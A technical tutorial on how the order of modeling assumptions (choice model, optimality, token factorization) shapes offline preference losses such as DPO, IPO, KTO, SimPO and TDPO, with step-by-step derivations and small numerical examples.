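# How the order of modeling assumptions changes derived preference optimization objectives

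## Offline preference losses and the three assumptions behind them

An offline preference loss is a formula for training a language model on a fixed set of human judgements about its answers. Usually, a person has read two answers to the same question and marked the better one, and training makes the marked answer more probable relative to the other. The best-known loss of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to replace a longer procedure based on reinforcement learning. Its many variants include identity preference optimization (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO).

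Each loss is derived mathematically from assumptions about how people choose between answers, which model would be best, and how an answer divides into the small pieces of text that the model produces. Two derivations can use the same assumptions and still produce different losses because they introduce the assumptions in a different order. In other cases the order makes no difference.

### Basic terms

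A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y. Researchers call this distribution a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions.

Suppose a rater compares two responses to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and marks "Canberra" as better than "Sydney". This gives a preference pair in which "Canberra" is the preferred response y_w (w for winning) and "Sydney" is the dispreferred response y_l (l for losing). Raters make mistakes, so suppose that only three in four would choose "Canberra".

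A reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good a response is. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from choices. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first response. A difference of zero gives one half, and a difference of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) gives three quarters. A reward for "Canberra" that is 1.1 higher than the reward for "Sydney" therefore fits the raters in the example.

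Training starts from a model that can already answer questions, usually after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good responses. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model, π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses y drawn from π for a prompt x, of each response's log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

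Suppose the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 2% and "Sydney" 8%, with the rest spread over longer phrasings, and that partway through training the model being trained gives them 3% and 6%. The log-ratio is then log(3/2), about 0.41, for "Canberra" and log(6/8), about −0.29, for "Sydney". DPO treats the log-ratio times a positive constant β as a reward, called the implicit reward. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, which is about 0.69 here if β = 1.

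### From two stages to one loss

Before DPO, the standard way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its first stage fits a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Fitting minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the preference pairs, so that preferred responses come to score higher. The second stage leaves the reward model fixed and trains the policy to maximize the KL-regularized objective,

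E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses that the policy itself produces. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model. The penalty is there, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, because the reward model is accurate only on text close to its own training data, and because a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

The second stage requires the most compute and memory. Because text consists of discrete tokens, ordinary differentiation does not work on this objective, so it is usually optimized with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must be in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates future reward. The policy also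 has to generate new responses at every gradient step. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe the procedure as slow and, on distributed hardware, quite unstable. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open-source versions of the RLHF pipeline, and most of the available "aligned" models had only had supervised fine-tuning.

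DPO merges the two stages into one, with no separate reward model. Its loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two responses in each pair, and Lambert writes it in four lines of code. The policy generates nothing during training. DPO is therefore "offline" as *Generalized Preference Optimization* defines the word, meaning that the data are not collected interactively with the model being trained.

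Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, rate DPO as weaker than RLHF on prompts unlike the training data, and as less suited to long reasoning, where a single mistake counts against the entire response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the two methods by the approximations they make. RLHF replaces comparisons with rewards for individual responses and relies on a reward model to score new responses that no rater has seen. DPO avoids this reliance on a reward model but still replaces comparisons with rewards.

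### The three assumptions

The choice model is an assumption about a pair of responses. It gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where ≻ stands for preference. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The model also rules out some patterns of preference. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards can reproduce their choices.

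The optimality assumption is about a whole policy, meaning the full distribution over responses to a prompt. It takes the policy in the formula to be the exact maximizer of the KL-regularized objective. When the model can represent any distribution at all, that maximizer has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by the partition function Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example, with β = 1, the reward gap of 1.1 multiplies the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" by three, from 1:4 to 3:4. The optimal policy still favours "Sydney" because the reference model favoured that wrong answer and β = 1 is large enough to preserve the preference.

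The factorization assumption is about a token. A language model computes the probability of a response as a product of next-token probabilities,

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_(T−1)),

where T is the number of tokens. For the model itself this is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly. The reward is another matter. A derivation may also suppose that the reward of a response is a sum of smaller rewards, one for each prefix, a prefix being the response cut off after its first token, its second, and so on. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that every reward function has such a split. This is a weak requirement, since one can always put the whole reward on the complete response and zero on every shorter prefix. The split begins to matter when another assumption makes use of the pieces.

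### When the order matters

Derivation steps that only rewrite an equation that already holds can come early or late without affecting the loss. The standard example is applying the chain rule of probability to a finished loss. The log-ratio of a response equals the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so substituting this sum into the DPO loss leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged for every policy.

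The order of assumptions can change the derived loss when an earlier assumption changes what a later one applies to. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry model to two complete responses and splits them into tokens afterwards. Oi and colleagues first split the responses and introduce a reward for each prefix, then apply the Bradley–Terry model to each pair of prefixes. Their loss, autoregressive DPO, has a separate sigmoid for each position instead of one for the whole response.

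Two-token responses with margins of +2 and −2 at the two positions illustrate the difference. In DPO the margins cancel, and the loss is −log σ(0), about 0.69. In autoregressive DPO each position has its own loss, about 0.127 and 2.127, and the total is 2.25. If both margins are zero instead, the DPO loss is still 0.69, but the autoregressive loss drops to 1.39.

This difference in the loss comes from applying the choice model to prefixes, not from early factorization alone. Oi and colleagues point to a 2024 analysis in which Rafailov and others interpret DPO token by token without changing the loss, since they keep a single comparison between complete responses.

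Order also matters because optimizing a policy and then restricting it to what a network can represent can give a different result from restricting first. No real network can represent every distribution over responses, but the derivation of DPO solves for the optimal policy as if it could, and only afterwards restricts the search to policies the network can represent. The second stage of RLHF searches among those policies from the start. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO in the restricted case amounts to projecting the true reward onto the rewards that the network can express, and the result depends on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data.

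A different problem arises when someone applies an equation that is true of the optimal policy to a policy still in training. At the optimum, the implicit reward equals the true reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes the policy being trained for the optimal policy, so the implicit reward is only an estimate until training has finished. In the capital-city example, training begins at the reference model, where the margin is zero and the implied chance of a person choosing "Canberra" is one half. When the policy's probability reaches 3% for "Canberra" and 6% for "Sydney", the implied chance is two thirds. The average loss over many raters has then fallen from 0.69 to 0.58, close to its minimum of 0.56, but the policy is still twice as likely to answer "Sydney" as "Canberra".

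Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, define a region of such policies, which have improved on the reference model but still favour the dispreferred response. They argue that training can get stuck there as the gradient weakens. They also conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives only if the optimal policy ranks every preferred response above its rival. This is too strong as a claim about where the two methods end up, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimal policies of DPO and two-stage RLHF coincide whenever the reward-fitting problem has a solution and the policy class is unrestricted. Consistent with that proof, both methods in the example arrive at odds of 3:4 with unlimited data, with "Sydney" ahead. The argument by Yang and colleagues still shows that a falling DPO loss during training does not guarantee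 that the policy has come to prefer the right response.

### Five losses side by side

Some losses in this family are not strictly derived. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive IPO from an optimality assumption but drop the Bradley–Terry model. Their objective uses the probability that people prefer a response in place of a hidden reward.

KTO uses single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the reward as a log-ratio from the outset, then pass it through a value function modelled on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. They mention the optimal policy as a second way to justify the same reward.

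Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model. Their reward is the average log-probability per token, which they chose because it resembles the quantity that guides text generation, and they add a target margin γ by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) later connected SimPO to an optimality assumption by interpreting it as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, with length normalization and the target margin.

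In the table, h is the log-ratio of a complete response, and h_t is the log-ratio of the token at position t. The labels w and l mark the preferred and dispreferred responses. The letter a is the average log-probability per token. In KTO, z_0 is the reference point, an estimate of the KL divergence, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for desirable and undesirable responses. The IPO loss uses β in place of the original paper's τ.

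| Method | Loss on one example | Order in which the assumptions enter |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(h_w − h_l)) | Optimality, then Bradley–Terry on complete responses; factorization last, as an exact rewriting |
| Autoregressive DPO | −Σ_t log σ(β(h_w,t − h_l,t)) | Factorization of policy and reward, then an optimal-policy formula for each next token, then Bradley–Terry on each pair of prefixes |
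| IPO | (h_w − h_l − 1/(2β))² | Optimality for an objective built on preference probabilities, without Bradley–Terry; factorization last, as an exact rewriting |
| KTO | Desirable: λ_D(1 − σ(β(h − z_0))); undesirable: λ_U(1 − σ(β(z_0 − h))) | Log-ratio reward by definition, then a value function in place of a choice model; optimality as additional support; factorization last, as an exact rewriting |
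| SimPO | −log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ) | Factorization, through the per-token average, then Bradley–Terry with a target margin; optimality only in a later interpretation |

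## The standard derivation of DPO, step by step

The derivation of DPO starts with the second stage of RLHF, finding the policy that would be optimal for a given reward. It then solves that formula for the reward, so that the policy can replace the reward in the first stage's loss. Rafailov and colleagues call this a change of variables.

### Seven steps from objective to loss

1. Write down the objective. For a prompt x, maximize over all policies π

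   Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

This step assumes an unrestricted policy class. It also assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability, since the log-ratio would otherwise be undefined. The reward r can be any function, and nothing yet connects it to human choices.

2. Find the maximizer. Let π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The objective then equals

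   β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximizer. This step introduces the optimality assumption.

3. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

   r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

This step is algebra and needs no new assumption. The formula is not yet usable because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

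4. Insert the reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The choice model enters here, with the assumption that raters choose according to the true reward, and π* now stands for the policy that is optimal for that reward. The probability that they prefer y_w to y_l is the sigmoid of

   β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − β log Z(x).

5. Cancel Z(x). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two terms in Z(x) are equal and drop out. If the responses answered different prompts, a difference between two unknown partition functions would remain. Rafailov and colleagues show that the cancellation also works for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses.

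6. Replace π* with the policy in training, π_θ, where θ stands for the network's parameters, and choose θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

   L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

The average runs over the preference pairs. The minimizer is π* only if some setting of θ reproduces π* and the recorded choices follow the probabilities in step 5.

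7. Apply the chain rule, so that training code can compute each log π_θ(y|x) token by token. This leaves the loss as it was, although the token-by-token form allows other readings, which the next section covers.

### An example with three responses

Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has only three possible responses, with the reference probabilities and true rewards shown in the table. The last column is the log-ratio log(π*/π_ref).

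| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref · exp(reward) | π* | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal policy. Its average reward is 1.350 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.323, so it scores 1.027 on the objective. The reference model scores 0.7. A policy that always gave the third response would get a reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of 1.609, so it would score 0.391.

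The log-ratio differs from the true reward by the same amount in every row, log Z = 1.027. This constant cancels when we subtract the first log-ratio from the third, which leaves the exact reward gap of 2. The implied probability that a rater prefers the third response to the first is σ(2), or 88%.

Adding a function of the prompt to the reward does not change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the optimal policy either. They also prove that among all rewards that differ only by such a function, exactly one equals β times a log-ratio. DPO can therefore represent every pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows, as long as the policy class is unrestricted.

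The reward gap can be recovered even when the optimal policy favours the wrong response. With β = 3, the optimal probabilities are about 0.382, 0.320 and 0.298, so the first response is still the most probable. The log-ratios of the third and first responses differ by two thirds, and multiplying by β again gives the reward gap of 2. The substitution in step 4 is an identity for any β, so it does not need Yang and colleagues' condition that the optimal policy must favour the preferred response.

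### Choice model first or optimality first

Two-stage RLHF uses the same assumptions in the opposite order, with the choice model first and optimality second. If the policy class is unrestricted, both orders lead to the same policy. This is because the formula in step 2 pairs each policy that gives every response a positive probability with exactly one reward function, up to a shift that depends on the prompt. Finding the best reward function and converting it into a policy is therefore equivalent to searching over policies directly. In the example, with unlimited comparisons among all three responses, the reward model learns reward gaps of 1 and 1. The second stage converts these into probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, which also minimize the DPO loss.

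Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give conditions under which both methods reach the best possible value of the regularized objective:

- The raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reward model can represent the true reward.
- The policy class contains the optimal policy.
- Data are unlimited and both methods optimize exactly.

In this setting, the reference model generates both responses in each pair. If it gives every response a positive probability, the comparisons determine every reward difference.

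In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a related result that holds on any dataset, however small, and doesn't require raters to follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policies can, and the policy class contains the policy that best fits the data out of all possible policies, then two-stage RLHF and DPO have the same solution. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a general property of maximum likelihood, which gives the same answer whichever variables describe the model.

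The reward model and the policy often differ in capacity. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system that used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. If the reward model can't represent the true reward but the policy class contains the optimum, DPO still reaches the optimum, while two-stage RLHF may not. Two-stage RLHF can have the advantage when the policy class is the limiting factor, as a later section discusses.

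The methods can also need different amounts of data to approach the same solution. Shi and colleagues construct a task where the true reward is linear and depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n. A reward model restricted to k features reduces the error to about (k log d)/n, which is much smaller when few features matter. This constructed example shows that a gap can exist, but not how large it is for language models.

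DPO and PPO can also produce different results because one optimizes the objective better than the other. In an early test, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods had the same objective, so PPO probably optimized it less well. Swamy and colleagues cite many later comparisons in which two-stage online training outperformed purely offline methods, so the early result does not generalize.

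### Replacing the KL penalty

The logarithm in the DPO loss comes from the KL divergence in step 1. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace that penalty with a more general one, called an f-divergence:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(u(y)), where u(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

The function f satisfies f(1) = 0, so the penalty is zero when the policy equals the reference model. Choosing f(u) = u log u recovers the KL divergence.

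Cancellation now takes more care, because solving for the reward with a partition function, as in step 3, puts Z(x) inside the derivative f′. For the KL divergence, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, so log Z(x) separates into its own term. For other choices of f, it generally does not separate, and the two copies of Z(x) in the Bradley–Terry model do not cancel.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by treating the problem as constrained optimization. At the optimum,

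r(x, y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ(x) − α(y).

Here λ(x) is a multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier α(y) keeps the probability of y from going negative, and it is zero whenever that probability is positive. If the optimal policy gives every response some probability, all the α(y) vanish. Only λ(x) remains, and it cancels between two responses to the same prompt just as β log Z(x) did. The result is the f-DPO loss,

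−log σ(β f′(u(y_w)) − β f′(u(y_l))).

The theorem requires a reference model that gives every response a positive probability and an invertible f′ that is undefined at zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) later gave a more exact condition. For a continuous f with a continuous derivative that has a limit at zero, the substitution works if and only if f′(u) tends to −∞ as u approaches zero. The marginal penalty for lowering a response's probability then grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the optimal policy never reduces it to zero. The paper also shows that f need not be convex, although Wang and colleagues had assumed that it was.

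| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | Limit of f′ at zero | Gives an f-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | Yes |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | Yes |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | −2 | No |
| Chi-squared plus KL (χPO) | (u − 1)²/2 + u log u | u + log u | −∞ | Yes |
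| SquaredPO | (log u)²/2 | (log u)/u | −∞ | Yes |

The three-response example shows how the chi-squared penalty fails. With β = 0.25, the optimal policy is (0, 0.36, 0.64), which gives the first response zero probability. The formula β f′(u) then gives a reward gap of 1.6 between the third and first responses, but the true gap is 2. The missing 0.4 is the multiplier α for the first response. With β = 1, all three responses have positive probability and the formula works. But the derivation has to hold for every reward and every β, so the chi-squared penalty alone isn't enough. χPO fixes this by adding a KL term.

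Changing the penalty also changes how training can produce a large margin. Under the forward KL penalty, the implicit reward is −β π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), which is always negative. Raising the preferred response's probability can therefore increase the margin by only a limited amount, whereas lowering the dispreferred response's probability can increase it without limit.

Wang and colleagues compared these penalties by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The ordinary KL penalty reached an alignment accuracy of 67.2% and Jensen–Shannon 66.8%, but forward KL reached only 54.3%. The less accurate penalties produced more diverse responses, with entropy rising from 12.25 under ordinary KL to 13.01 under forward KL.

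SquaredPO, the loss that Pipano and colleagues propose, did better than DPO in long training runs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's. After one pass through the data, DPO won 51.8% of comparisons and SquaredPO won 50.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, DPO won 34.7% and SquaredPO won 51.0%. Neither method improved much on the original model, so SquaredPO's advantage was mainly that it avoided getting worse. These win rates come from a single model and dataset.

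One can change the penalty without changing the choice model. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the KL penalty, the sigmoid and the logistic loss in standard DPO look inseparable because they all derive from one function, the log-loss. They prove that a much wider range of reward formulas and losses is compatible with any choice model in a broad family, including models where raters may decline to choose.

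### The gradient, and what the loss leaves open

Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

A step against this gradient pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the dispreferred one's down. The sigmoid in front is a weight. It is one half at the start of training, approaches one when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, and approaches zero when the margin is large. Rafailov and colleagues report that models can degenerate without it. (An appendix to their paper prints the two rewards inside the sigmoid in the opposite order, which would put the most weight on pairs already ranked correctly. The version in the main text is the right one.)

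Raters disagree, so the same pair can appear with either label. If they prefer y to y′ with probability p, and m is the margin of y over y′, averaging over the labels gives an update proportional to

(p − σ(m)) · (∇log π_θ(y|x) − ∇log π_θ(y′|x)).

For the third and first responses in the example, p is 0.88 and the factor starts at 0.38. It reaches zero when the margin equals the true reward gap of 2. If the data contain only one label for a pair, the observed p is 1, and the factor shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

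The loss and the weight depend only on differences between log-ratios, so adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both responses leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. When the comparisons connect all possible responses, such a shift is impossible because the policy's probabilities must add up to one. Real datasets usually contain only two of the astronomical number of possible responses to each prompt, so the probabilities of those two can rise or fall together as probability moves from or to the others.

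Suppose raters in the example compare only the first and third responses. The policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) minimizes the DPO loss, but so does (0.068, 0.732, 0.200), which has the same log-ratio difference of 2. The second policy gives 73% of its probability to a response that no rater saw. Two-stage RLHF doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the comparisons don't determine the second response's reward, and a reward model that scored it at about 2.9 would produce the same policy. In practice, the network and its training determine which minimizer is chosen. Later sections report how often the preferred response loses probability.

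Pipano and colleagues show that the derivation can't rule out the second policy either. They restrict the penalty in the step 1 objective to responses that appear in the data and prove that the same loss follows, for KL and for every other penalty that gives an f-DPO loss. In the example, (0.068, 0.732, 0.200) is the optimal policy for this weaker objective. A low DPO loss is therefore compatible with an objective that does nothing to keep the probabilities of unseen responses near those of the reference model.

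Guo and colleagues locate the problem by splitting the loss into two parts. In the averaged update above, p − σ(m) equals (p − 1/2) + (1/2 − σ(m)). Only the first part depends on the raters' preferences. The second pulls every margin back towards zero, its value at the reference model. Because the second part doesn't depend on labels, it could be computed for any pair of responses, but standard DPO computes it only for labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that applying it to all pairs removes the underdetermination, provided that a minimizer exists. Enumerating all pairs is infeasible, so their method, PRO, treats all the unlabelled responses as one combined response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses.

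## Token-level derivations that keep one comparison per response

A derivation of DPO can also begin with the factorization assumption instead of ending with it. It then treats generating a response as a series of decisions, one per token, and applies the optimality assumption to each decision. Raters still compare complete responses, so the derivation applies the Bradley–Terry model last, once per pair of responses.

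With this order, the derived loss depends on how each step accounts for the value of later tokens. Calculating that value under the best policy gives the DPO loss. Calculating it under the reference model adds an extra term. Omitting it leaves partition functions that do not cancel.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In a token-level Markov decision process, the state s_t at step t is the prompt x and the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, y_t. Appending y_t to s_t gives the next state. The process starts at s_1 = x and stops when the model produces an end-of-response token. Each action earns a token reward r(s_t, y_t), and a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards.

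In the second stage of RLHF, PPO optimizes the policy token by token. It assigns the reward model's score to the last token, and earlier tokens receive only the penalty for departing from the reference model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out the mismatch between this optimization and DPO's response-level derivation, and derives DPO again within the token-level process.

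The KL-regularized objective stays the same, but the chain rule now splits the KL penalty into one penalty for each token.

### How the values telescope

A token can be worth choosing because of what it makes possible later. The soft value V(s) measures this. It is the best total that any policy can expect from state s onwards, counting rewards minus KL penalties. It is zero once the response is complete, and the earlier values follow by working backwards:

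Q(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_(t+1)),

V(s_t) = β log Σ_z π_ref(z|s_t) exp(Q(s_t, z)/β).

Here z runs over the vocabulary, and Q is the value of choosing one particular token. The value is called "soft" because the second formula is a smoothed maximum. Rafailov and colleagues include β log π_ref in Q, which changes the notation but not the result. The derivation then takes four steps.

1. Find the optimal next-token probabilities. They are

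   π*(y_t|s_t) = π_ref(y_t|s_t) exp((Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t))/β).

This has the same form as the optimal policy for whole responses, with exp(V(s_t)/β) as the partition function for one prefix.

2. Solve for the token reward:

   r(s_t, y_t) = β log(π*(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)) + V(s_t) − V(s_(t+1)).

3. Add up the token rewards. The first token contributes −V(s_2) and the second contributes +V(s_2), so they cancel, and the same happens at every later position. Such a sum is said to telescope. Because the value at the end is zero, only the starting value is left:

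   Σ_t r(s_t, y_t) = β Σ_t log(π*(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)) + V(x).

4. Insert these totals into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the original DPO loss.

The starting value V(x) equals β log Z(x), the term that cancels in the response-level derivation. The token-level derivation also requires both responses to be complete. If a length limit cuts one off, the value of its last state may not be zero, which would leave a term that depends on where the text stopped.

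### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, each either "a" or "b". The reference model gives "a" and "b" equal probability at each position, and β = 1. The response "aa" has a reward of 2, and the other three responses have a reward of 0. The response-level formula gives "aa" a probability of e²/(e² + 3), or about 0.711.

If we put the reward on the last token and normalize each step separately, ignoring later rewards, the first token has no reward, so "a" keeps its probability of one half. After "a", a second "a" has probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.881. The probability of "aa" is the product, 0.440.

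The loss of probability comes from the partition functions of the prefixes. The average of exp(reward) under the reference model is (e² + 1)/2, or about 4.19, after "a" and 1 after "b". Normalizing each step separately divides by these numbers, and nothing corrects for the difference between them. The log-ratio of "aa" still exceeds that of "ab" by 2, the correct reward gap, because the two responses share the prefix "a". But it exceeds the log-ratio of "ba" by only 0.566, which is short of the correct gap of 2 by log 4.19 − log 1, or 1.434.

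Soft values restore this difference to the choice of first token. The value after "a" is 1.434 and the value after "b" is 0, so the optimal first token is "a" with probability 4.19/(4.19 + 1), or 0.807. Multiplying by 0.881 gives 0.711 again. The token log-ratios are now 0.479 and 0.566 for "aa", and −0.954 and 0 for "ba", so the totals differ by exactly 2.

Another defect of step-by-step normalization is that its result depends on how the reward is split across tokens. For example, the first "a" could receive a reward of 2, and a "b" after it a reward of −2. Every complete response would keep the same total reward, so the optimal probability of "aa" would still be 0.711, but normalizing each step separately would give 0.776 instead of 0.440.

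### What a token's log-ratio measures

Rearranging the second step of the derivation shows that β times a token's log-ratio equals r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t). This is the token's optimal advantage (the value of choosing it minus the value of the state before the choice), not its own reward. In the example, the first "a" has zero reward but a log-ratio of 0.479 because it makes "aa" possible.

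Comparisons between complete responses cannot recover the original token rewards, because the same total can be split among tokens in different ways. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) treat two token rewards as equivalent if they differ only by the change in some function of the state. Andrew Ng and others showed in 1999 that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues add that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, and prove that log-ratios can represent every class of equivalent rewards.

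Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit assignment in a Pythia 2.8B model they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The token log-ratios changed at both errors and little elsewhere. The model had apparently learned which words mattered from labels on complete summaries alone. The evidence is a few illustrated cases, though, not a measured error rate.

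The derivation also predicts that searching for a probable response under the optimal policy is equivalent to searching for a high-reward response using a value function. The paper tests this with beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, five beams improved the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15% over a single beam. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The paper interprets the decline as over-optimization of an imperfect learned reward.

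### TDPO: values under the reference model

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, also factor the response first and keep one comparison per pair. Their method, TDPO, has a different loss because it defines the future differently. Let V_ref(s) be the average reward still to come if the reference model writes the rest, and let Q_ref(s, z) be the same average after first choosing token z. The reference model's advantage is A_ref = Q_ref − V_ref. At each step, TDPO looks for next-token probabilities that maximize

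E[A_ref(s_t, z)] − β KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t)).

This objective comes from trust region policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in limited steps. Zeng and colleagues prove that a policy earns at least as much reward as the reference model if its expected advantage is never negative. The target is therefore one step of improvement on the reference model, and the resulting policy may not be the best one.

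The maximizer has a partition function Z(s_t) for every prefix, and solving for Q_ref gives

Q_ref(s_t, z) = β log(π*(z|s_t)/π_ref(z|s_t)) + β log Z(s_t).

The preferred and dispreferred responses pass through different prefixes, so these terms do not cancel between them. They cancel within each step instead. The advantage subtracts the average of Q_ref over the reference model's choices, and β log Z(s_t) appears both in Q_ref and in that average. But the average also contains log-ratios, and the reference model's average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref‖π*). Subtracting it leaves

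A_ref(s_t, y_t) = β log(π*(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)) + β KL(π_ref(·|s_t)‖π*(·|s_t)).

The choice model is still Bradley–Terry on complete responses, because the advantages of any policy telescope to the total reward minus a starting value. Write K for the sum of KL(π_ref‖π) over all positions in a response, which Zeng and colleagues call the sequential KL divergence. The first version of their loss, TDPO₁, is

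−log σ(β(h_w − h_l) + β(K_w − K_l)).

The extra term therefore comes from the optimality assumption, before the choice model enters. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, the value of a state is β times the logarithm of its partition function, so subtracting it leaves only the log-ratio. TDPO subtracts a plain average, which is smaller by β KL(π_ref‖π*). Computing this correction requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, whereas DPO needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the response.

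In the two-token example, the reference model's average reward is 1 after "a" and 0 after "b". TDPO therefore gives the first "a" a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.731, and "aa" a probability of 0.644. The log-ratios of "aa" and "ba" differ by 1.566, and their sequential KL divergences differ by 0.434. The two differences add up to 2, so TDPO₁ fits the raters' preferences as well as DPO does, but with a different policy.

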